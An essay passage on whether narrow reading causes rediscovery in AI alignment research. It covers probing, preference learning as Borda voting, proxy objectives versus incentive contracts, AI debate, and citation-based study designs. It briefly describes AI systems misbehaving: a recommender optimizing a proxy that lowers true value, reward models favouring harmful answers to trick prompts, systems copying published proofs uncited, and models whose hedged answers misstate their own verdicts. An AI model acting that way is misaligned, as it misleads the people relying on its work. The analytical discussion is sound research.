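The replies to the post show why a missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know the earlier work. One reader suspected that causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a network computes, duplicated work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. One of the method's developers answered that the team had known that work well, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. Someone classifying papers by their reference lists alone could easily have recorded this as a rediscovery. If the developer's answer is accurate,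 it wasn't one, although authors have an obvious interest in saying that they knew the literature.

Another reader thought that finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for reasoning about causes, reinvented a branch of machine learning called causal representation learning. When asked to show where the earlier work did the same thing, the reader retreated to a weaker claim. The two approaches were distinct, the reader now said, but they addressed the same question, and people who didn't know the existing answers were unlikely to improve on them. This is a reasonable worry that earlier work is underused, but the reader was no longer alleging that anyone had published an old result. Someone later disputed even the weaker claim, arguing that Garrabrant knew the standard theory of causality, developed by Judea Pearl, and had explicitly extended it.

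Some readers rejected the charge of reinvention more broadly. Casper had argued that explaining a network amounts to writing a program that behaves the same way, so interpretability researchers should learn from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. One reader agreed that program synthesis might deserve more attention but thought it far too strong to call the existing work reinvention. Another defended reinvention and reframing as valuable in themselves. A new description can suggest new experiments, but researchers who offer one can still cite the old description.

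### What was new, and relations since

The newcomers also found things that the older group hadn't. The best example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. In the text "A B A B A", one head marks each position with the token that came just before it. A second head, the induction head, matches the final "A" to the positions marked "A", which contain "B", and raises the probability that "B" comes next.

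Language researchers had already described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) explained how pairs of heads work together, though not how the model recognizes that the text is a repeating pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe, themselves language researchers, credit them with going beyond the earlier studies.

Relations between the two groups have improved. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. In August 2025, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire brought academic and industry researchers together to discuss the next five years of the subject. Potts, one of the academics whose work the causal scrubbing team had forgotten to cite, contributed *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability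 research* (2025) to the meeting. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) that the quarrel led to a productive dialogue, but report that universities haven't widely adopted the word "mechanistic".

By November 2026 Saphra was a co-author of Barez and colleagues' survey, which describes scattered communities converging under one name. Its history of the subject goes back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 analysis of what simple networks can represent, and it covers the old criticisms of probing and the control experiments that answered them. A newcomer who starts from this survey is much more likely to find the precursors than one who started from a 2022 guide. But surveys have more room for history than conference papers do, and people who agree to write one together are already on good terms. To find out whether ordinary papers have changed, one could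 take new papers on probing or sparse autoencoders each year and count how many cite any work on the method from before 2020.

### Human preferences as votes

Developers who train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $a$ a score $u(a)$ and assumes that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

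$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.41 gives about 60%. Developers choose the scores that best fit the recorded comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The formula treats all the comparisons as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied comparisons made by people who want different things, and proved that the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

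Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each first place earns two points and each second place one:

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

A beats each of the others by a majority, but B has the most points and the highest fitted score. The model's scores also imply that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

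This happens because one score per answer can't reproduce all three percentages. Without any adjustment for overfitting, the best fit satisfies, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the actual share of comparisons in which people prefer $a$ to $c$. The right-hand side is the answer's average Borda points. The fitted scores therefore have to match each answer's total number of wins, even if they get the individual contests wrong. A higher score always means a higher total, so the two rankings agree. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, so real systems will follow the rule only roughly.

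B could be the right winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether a majority winner should beat a broadly acceptable compromise. Developers who used the standard method had in effect taken a side in that dispute, probably without knowing it.

Voters can change the result of a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretend to like C better than B, the points become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett on this weakness, and infer that people who rate answers may have a reason to lie.

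Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the 20% who need it and annoys everyone else by 1 unit. Including it produces an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't record how strongly the user prefers one answer.

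The paper clearly extends earlier work and properly credits it. It cites several works on voting and notes that Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014, without considering influences that the data don't record. Its additions include the result about averages and a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In a test on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the standard scoring model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A cautious version of the new method, which judges an answer by the low end of its range, did so 13.4% of the time. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

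The case does show a delay. Rajkumar and Agarwal's paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference three years before the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues that helped popularize this kind of training. As far as Siththaranjan and colleagues knew, no one worked out what the connection with voting meant for people with conflicting preferences until 2023. By then developers had trained many chatbots this way. Earlier contact with voting theorists might have shortened the delay, but Rajkumar and Agarwal had already published the necessary clue at a machine-learning conference.

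### Proxy objectives and incentive contracts

Economists have studied for decades what happens when an employer can reward only part of a job. The best-known model comes from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure results on only one of them. Schools can measure test scores, for example, but can hardly measure whether pupils become better at solving unfamiliar problems. The best rate of pay for each unit of measured output is

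$$\alpha = \frac{b_1 - b_2\,\dfrac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(c_{11} - \dfrac{c_{12}^2}{c_{22}}\right)}$$

The employer gains $b_1$ from a little more effort on the measured task and $b_2$ from a little more on the other. The $c$ terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises, and $c_{12}$ measures how much more burdensome one task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the other. The denominator accounts for luck, so the rate is lower when the measurement is noisier ($\sigma^2$) or the worker dislikes risk more ($r$).

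In the numerator, $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is the number of units of effort that each extra unit on the measured task draws away from the unmeasured one. If that ratio is 0.5, $b_1$ is 1 and the two tasks are equally valuable, the numerator is 0.5, half what it would be if the employer cared only about the measured task. If the unmeasured task is twice as valuable, the numerator is 0, and the employer does best to pay a fixed salary. The model assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it, as most teachers do.

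Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, applied a related idea to machines. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The robot then improves the world by that objective for as long as it can. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. If $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ its value to the person and $C(s) \le 0$ the limit on resources, the main theorem depends on whether the set

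$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is bounded for every level of value $u$. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, the robot eventually drives the person's utility below any level you care to name, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. When it fails, some incomplete objective escapes this result.

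Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only revenue and engagement into the objective. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. With an invented starting point, and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the system might develop like this:

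| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first both the objective and the true value rise, because the system uses spare resources and the designers had neglected revenue. After the midpoint the objective keeps rising, so anyone watching only that would still see progress, but the true value falls and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

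Both models show that rewarding what you can measure draws resources away from what you can't, but their results differ. Holmström and Milgrom worked out how strongly to reward a person who dislikes effort and risk, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked what a tireless machine does in the long run. Halving the person's pay makes them work less hard on the measured task, but halving the machine's reward changes nothing, because whatever maximizes a quantity also maximizes half of it.

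The economists' best-known remedy therefore doesn't carry over to a machine with a single objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest others, such as stopping the robot from changing attributes that its objective leaves out, or updating the objective as circumstances change. For each update, they recommend that the person choose the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. They prove that if the robot doesn't waste resources, this helps for a while, but then the person has to choose again.

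Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't cite Holmström and Milgrom. Four of their 36 references are to economics, law or management, including Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. They also cite *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a 2018 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield that discusses Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper at some length. Hadfield-Menell plainly knew the economists' result, so this wasn't a rediscovery. The 2018 paper brought the problem into AI alignment from economics, and the later paper proves a new theorem about it.

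Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared the reward function of an AI system to a contract that can't cover every situation. They used no formulas and cited dozens of works from economics and law. They concluded from Holmström and Milgrom that designers may have to reward an easily measured result less than they could. A self-driving car, for example, might need a smaller reward for speed if the reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable. The objection about halving doesn't apply to this advice, because changing one of several rewards alters the balance between them.

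Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because a worker has interests before signing the contract, while an AI system gets its goals from its designers. Yet a system with a flawed reward function may still act against its designers' wishes. They thought the most useful lesson came from law. If a contract to move boxes doesn't mention a vase in the way, a person will still walk around it, because courts, customs and conscience fill the gaps in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A citation count would include the references to law, but it wouldn't measure how much a reader must understand to turn this observation into a working system.

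### Debate and the study of argument

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems defend different answers to a question, a person decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped this would let a person judge answers they couldn't have found or checked alone, because exposing the other system's mistakes helps a system win.

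*Alignment Gaps*, an online survey of four alignment topics, criticizes the debate proposal for not mentioning about two decades of research on argument between artificial agents. Researchers in that field define dialogue games by specifying which moves an agent may make (such as asserting, challenging, asking or conceding), who may move when, and which claims stand at the end. They have also studied how the rules affect whether agents reach true conclusions. This work is clearly relevant to debate, but the survey's author admits to a bias towards argumentation research, which is a reason for some caution about how central it should be.

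In their work on debate, Irving and colleagues drew on complexity theory, an older field that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win from a position in a long board game. A judge with limited time can't check all of Black's possible replies. In a debate, one side names White's best move, the other names Black's best answer, and they continue until the game ends. The judge has to check only this one game. If both debaters play perfectly, its result settles the original claim.

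A judge who can check only short proofs can settle the problems in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debate would let the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. They had understood the power of games like debate, in which players take turns, since the early 1980s, and Irving and colleagues openly presented their argument as an analogy with complexity theory. The new part was using the mathematics to supervise AI systems. The result depends on perfect play and a reliable judge, neither of which real debates can guarantee.

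The proposal would be a rediscovery only if it repeated a particular result from argumentation research, and *Alignment Gaps* names researchers and lines of work but no such result. The charge is better understood as underuse, which has some support. Researchers have since used methods from argumentation to formalize debate between AI systems in at least two ways, so the methods apply, though this doesn't show that they make debates more reliable. An experiment could test that by having the same models debate the same questions with and without formal rules for challenges and concessions, then comparing how often judges reach the right answer.

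A commenter on the survey doubted that every omission of this kind is a fault. The commenter hadn't known about argumentation games and was glad to learn of them, but compared some of the survey's demands to asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite research on mice. The survey's author replied that researchers needn't cite everything relevant, but should search briefly for closely related work and then mention it, explain why it doesn't apply, or show which problem it leaves unsolved. A sentence or two in the 2018 proposal would have met this standard.

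Much of the neglected research on argument appeared in artificial intelligence journals and conferences, and complexity theory is also part of computer science. Measuring the share of references to outside disciplines would therefore miss both what Irving and colleagues borrowed and what they left out. It would also miss most of the dispute over interpretability, because both communities study neural networks. Detecting these gaps would require dividing computer science into much smaller fields.

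## Whether narrow reading predicts rediscovery

Critics picked out the alignment cases one at a time, so the cases can't show whether narrow readers repeat old results more often than wide readers. A fair study would sample alignment papers regardless of whether anyone had criticized them, apply the five-question test to each, and compare the verdicts with how widely the authors read. No such study seems to exist for alignment or any other science.

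### The regression

The test could take the form of a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several influences at once:

$$\log\frac{P(R_i=1)}{1-P(R_i=1)} = \beta D_i + \gamma A_i + \alpha_{s(i)} + \tau_{t(i)}$$

$R_i$ is 1 if paper $i$ is a rediscovery and 0 otherwise, $D_i$ is its citation diversity, and $A_i$ is the average age of its references. Each subfield has its own constant $\alpha$ and each year its own constant $\tau$, so the regression compares papers from the same subfield and year. If narrow reading predicts rediscovery, $\beta$ is negative. With a $\beta$ of −2, for example, a rise of 0.3 in $D_i$ multiplies the odds of rediscovery by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55, which would lower a 10% chance to just under 6%.

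The equation should include the age of references, $A_i$, because researchers can also miss a precursor in their own discipline by ignoring old work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), which covers 71,500 language-processing papers from 1990 to 2021, found that many highly cited papers of the past decade cite work from a narrow range of years. Language-processing papers tend to cite older work from mathematics and linguistics, so a regression without $A_i$ could attribute the benefit of reading older papers to reading other disciplines.

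### Keeping the precursor out of the score

A paper that cites its precursor is by definition not a rediscovery. If the precursor comes from another discipline, the same citation raises the paper's diversity score, so diversity scores and rediscovery will be related even if reading habits have no effect.

Suppose 100 equally well-read teams each prove a theorem that an economist published in 1980. Half of them happen to hear of the economist's paper and cite it along with 19 works of computer science. The others cite 20 works of computer science. The first group's papers have a CFDI of 0.095 and the second group's have 0. The score separates imports from rediscoveries perfectly, even though all the teams read equally widely.

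The best solution is to measure breadth from papers the authors wrote before they began the project. The precursor also has to be removed from those reference lists, because a coder would treat an earlier citation to it as evidence that the authors knew it. For a team, it makes sense to pool the members' references, since one person who knows the older literature may be enough to prevent a rediscovery. However, alignment has many newcomers, who have few earlier papers to measure.

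Using earlier papers also guards against reverse causation, because a project can't change what researchers cited before it began. Researchers who are convinced that their idea is new may not look for older work, and so cite few outside sources. Researchers embarrassed by a critic may cite other disciplines generously afterward.

Another solution is to calculate diversity without the precursor's field. This works only for comparing rediscoveries with imports, since a paper without a precursor has no field to leave out. It also excludes the reading most likely to have helped. If the precursor is in economics, for example, a team's reading in economics doesn't count toward its diversity.

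Comparing only published papers can also hide an effect. Suppose 100 narrow teams and 100 broad teams start on a problem that someone has already solved, and 20 of the narrow teams and 50 of the broad ones find the existing solution and stop. If the rest publish, the narrow teams produce 80 rediscoveries and the broad teams 50, but the rediscovery rate among published papers is 100% in both groups.

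AI makes authors' earlier references less informative about whether they will rediscover existing work. *First Proof* is a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. According to Porto, the human judges in its second round found that systems sometimes solved a problem by reusing a published proof line by line without citing it. The human authors' earlier reading would predict little about a paper produced that way.

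### A gap that vanishes within subfields

Even with a sound measure of breadth, the raw comparison could mislead. Suppose that 20 of 100 narrow papers are rediscoveries, compared with 10 of 100 broad ones. Narrow reading seems to double the risk. But the papers come from two subfields, and only one of them has an older literature to repeat:

| Subfield | Narrow papers | Rediscoveries among them | Broad papers | Rediscoveries among them |
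|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an older literature | 80 | 20 (25%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Without one | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |

Within each subfield, narrow and broad papers have the same rate of rediscovery. The overall rate is twice as high for narrow papers because a larger share of them are in the subfield where rediscovery is possible. A change in the mix of papers can similarly look like a change in reading. A regression with a constant for each subfield would correctly estimate $\beta$ as zero.

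Holding the subfield fixed can also remove a real effect. Some researchers may work in the first subfield because they have read too little to know of other problems. Narrow reading would then cause rediscovery by leading people to problems that have already been studied heavily, and a comparison within subfields would not show this. A study should therefore report results with and without the subfield constants, and ask researchers how they chose their topics.

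### Who notices rediscoveries

Critics notice a rediscovery when they know the earlier work. Researchers in natural language processing recognized probing because they had used it themselves, but a control engineer who could recognize an old theorem in an alignment paper may never read one. Known cases of rediscovery will therefore mostly involve work from fields close to machine learning.

If reviewers spot repeated machine-learning results more often than repeated results from other fields, this could create a link between narrow reading and rediscovery where none exists. Suppose 10 of 100 narrow papers and 10 of 100 broad papers are rediscoveries. The 10 narrow rediscoveries repeat machine-learning results, and reviewers spot six of them. The 10 broad ones repeat results from economics and biology, and reviewers spot two. Narrow papers then appear to have three times the rediscovery rate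 of broad papers.

To avoid this, coders would have to search equally hard for precursors of every paper, without seeing its reference list. Language models could make that practical, but they tend to overstate how closely earlier work matches a new question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked six leading systems whether anyone had studied them. The systems' ordinary answers contained 43 claims that an earlier paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main respect, and 34 of those claims were wrong.

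When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Coders should therefore ask for a yes-or-no verdict on each pair of papers and supply the full texts where possible. They should not ask whether a paper is novel, because that question produced the largest gap between judgement and answer of the five phrasings Zyskind tried with two models.

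False alarms are probably more common in crowded subfields, because a paper with many near neighbours is more likely to look old. In a related experiment with constructed questions, Zyskind replaced the closest earlier paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The study also treats reviewers' acceptance as evidence that a question is new. A rediscovery that fooled the reviewers would therefore count as new, so these results don't show how well models catch such rediscoveries.

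False alarms weaken the result even if coders make them at the same rate for narrow and broad papers. Suppose 8% of narrow papers and 4% of broad ones are rediscoveries, and the coders catch all of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the other papers. The measured rates are then 12.6% and 8.8%, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to about 1.4.

### How many papers the test would need

In the example with 20 and 10 rediscoveries, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1 to 4. Two hundred papers would thus barely distinguish a doubled risk from no difference, even before adjusting for subfield. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

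$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

papers. That is 196 for rates of 20% and 10%, but 1,137 for rates of 4% and 2%, which may be more realistic. A specialist would have to check the closest matches for well over 2,000 papers.

Collections of known cases are much smaller or took years to build. Porto began with 33 papers withdrawn for duplication, seven of which the software could not read. According to Li and colleagues, the largest historical list of multiple discoveries, by Dean Keith Simonton, has 1,434 entries and took a decade of manual searching. Cases also cluster because some problems attract many teams. Ten alignment papers that repeated the same theorem from economics would provide much less evidence than ten unrelated rediscoveries.

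A less laborious design would start from confirmed rediscoveries and match each with several other papers from the same subfield and year. Logistic regression can still estimate $\beta$ from such a sample. But if critics supplied the confirmed cases, the sample would underrepresent the kinds of rediscovery they tend to miss.

### The survey of critical phenomena

The most detailed recent evidence of parallel discovery across disciplines concerns tipping points. As a heart, a market or a power grid nears one, disturbances take longer to die out and distant parts begin to move together. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (Stephenson and Macomber, 2026) argues that researchers in six to twelve fields developed corresponding ways to measure these effects, mostly unaware of each other's work. For example, physicists use the correlation length, while financial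 analysts use the Hurst exponent, which a hydrologist devised for the Nile.

To measure contact between the fields, Stephenson and Macomber chose 15 founding papers and collected 28,591 works that cite them. They then compared the share of citing papers from a different domain with the share they would expect if domains mixed at random:

| Period | Citing papers | From another domain | Expected |
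|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2005 | 2,281 | 63.8% | 80.5% |
| 2006–2015 | 9,969 | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| 2016–2026 | 14,110 | 55.5% | 75.5% |

The expected share comes from applying the CFDI formula to each domain's share of the papers. With the study's six domains it can't exceed 83.3%, so the 84.1% figure must involve another category or an error. Stephenson and Macomber acknowledge that random mixing is an unrealistic standard, because journals and reviewers keep fields apart, and they treat the gap as an upper limit on the true clustering. The direction of the result held up in their checks. Even if every unclassified paper in the last period came from another domain, the share would be 63.8%, below the expected 75.5%.

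These counts are weak evidence about whether the discoveries were independent. In every period, more than half of the citing papers came from another domain, so the domains were far from isolated. The counts also cover only who later cited the founding papers, and independence depends on what the founders had read. Much of the supposed parallel discovery happened between 1987 and 1995, which the study leaves out because it found only 34 citing papers from those years.

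The individual cases need qualification too. The cardiology method came from a group led by a statistical physicist, and the neuroscientists cited the physics. Stephenson and Macomber classify power-grid research as fully independent, but one of its two key papers appeared in a physics journal and the other has "critical points, and self-organization" in its title. Most of the measures correspond only loosely. Stephenson and Macomber show an exact mathematical equivalence for one pair, and only for certain kinds of data, so many of the other pairs would fail the first of the five questions. They also disclose that they plan to commercialize a related framework of their own, which they left out of the count.

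The greatest difficulty in linking narrow reading to rediscovery is that missing citations are used as evidence of both. The survey has no group of wide readers for comparison, and no record apart from citations of what anyone knew. It does include a good example of people remaining unaware of a connection despite close contact. Lawrence Mysak, who studies climate, and Leon Glass, who studies the heart, worked at the same university, played in the same orchestra and sometimes met on the bus. They didn't know that their research used the same mathematics until an outsider told them.

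### Shared references and replication in biomedicine

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, ran a regression close to the one needed for alignment, but it predicted replication rather than rediscovery. They checked published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene against a large set of experiments performed by robots. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data showed an effect in the same direction. The main analysis covered 2,493 claims that more than one paper had supported.

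Each claim's independence score uses the Jaccard index to measure how little the papers' reference lists overlap. Two papers with 30 references each, 10 of them shared, have 50 distinct references between them, so their overlap is 10/50 and their independence score is 0.8. When independence was analysed alone, moving from the lowest score in the data to the highest multiplied the odds of replication by 5.53 (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 11.84), which would raise an even chance to 85%. Centralization, which is high when a few scientists write most of the papers on a claim, multiplied the odds by 0.36.

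When Danchev and colleagues put all the influences into one model, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of shared references. Communities dominated by a few people tend to read the same papers, and the data can't show that shared reading does harm by itself. The score also doesn't measure disciplinary breadth, since five papers that cite only toxicology score as independent if each cites different toxicology papers.

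Failing to replicate is also a different problem from duplicating published work. Still, the robots' tests are a useful model for study design because they covered claims regardless of who had made them or what those people had read, so critics' attention could not bias the outcome.

### Patents, the closest test

The strongest evidence that access to earlier work reduces duplication comes from patents. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, US law required the patent office to publish them after 18 months by default, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether inventors then repeated the published inventions less often, by counting how often examiners cited an earlier patent when rejecting later claims as already known or obvious.

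Lück and colleagues' main comparison used 17,382 patents filed within a month of the change. Those filed just after it blocked 9.9% to 13.3% fewer later US claims than those filed just before, depending on the model. Counts from the European patent office and two other research designs gave smaller reductions, down to 2.9%. Applicants could opt out of early publication, and patents whose applicants did so showed no significant effect once they were matched with similar earlier ones, which makes it more likely that publication caused the reduction.

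In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) studied the same law and found that overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between distant but related ones. Inventors seem to have used earlier publication both to avoid close rivals and to borrow from more distant work.

Patent examiners look for precursors as part of their job, so these studies depend much less than the alignment cases do on a critic happening to notice one. But the law changed how soon inventors could read something, not how widely they chose to read, and alignment researchers can already look up most of the relevant economics. The patent studies therefore support the idea that unread work leads to duplication, but leave open whether people who cite more disciplines would find the right paper. A more direct experiment would search other disciplines for precursors on behalf of randomly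 chosen teams before they begin, then compare how many teams with and without the search later repeat an old result.

### What rediscovery costs and what it contributes

The most obvious harm from rediscovery is wasted work. A one-week search that could save a 30-week project saves time on average if the chance of finding a precursor exceeds one in 30. Lück and colleagues estimate that early publication saved inventors, lawyers and examiners at least 4.9 million hours over nine years, assuming ten hours per avoided rejection. They found no fall in research spending, so firms may have spent what they saved on other projects, or saved mainly on paperwork.

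People who don't know an older literature also repeat its mistakes. A newcomer who reinvents probing without the controls that language-processing researchers developed may publish a false result about a model's honesty, which is worse than a redundant one.

Rediscovery can deprive the first discoverer of credit. The best figures come from races, in which two teams finish at nearly the same time. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, examined 1,611 races to describe a protein's structure. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, which left them with 44% of the pair's total. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. If the same holds over longer periods, a famous AI company that repeats an obscure economist's result will probably get most of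 the credit, even if the economist published decades earlier.

Despite these costs, a rediscovery can independently confirm a result. In the biomedical data, claims from a single paper replicated 19.0% more often than chance, and those with the strongest published support 45.5% more often. The benefit depended on separate teams, since a well-supported claim studied only by a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from one paper. Agreement is most informative between groups that share neither authors nor reading, so isolation has some value here. However, *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* shows mathematically that a false result can be confirmed repeatedly. Confirmation also matters more for experiments than for theorems, since a second proof adds little confidence once a computer has checked the first.

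Different routes to the same result can produce different tools. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently reached equivalent conclusions about the limits of computation in 1936 and 1937, Church with a notation for functions and Turing with an imaginary machine. Computer scientists still use both. A new version of an idea may also reach people who would never have read the old one. Interpretability researchers, for example, brought probing to an audience worried about deceptive AI.

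Researchers can get most of these benefits even if they know about the earlier work when they publish. A team that discovers the precursor after finishing its own work gives up only the claim to have been first. It can still cite the precursor, report the agreement as confirmation and keep whatever is better in the new version.
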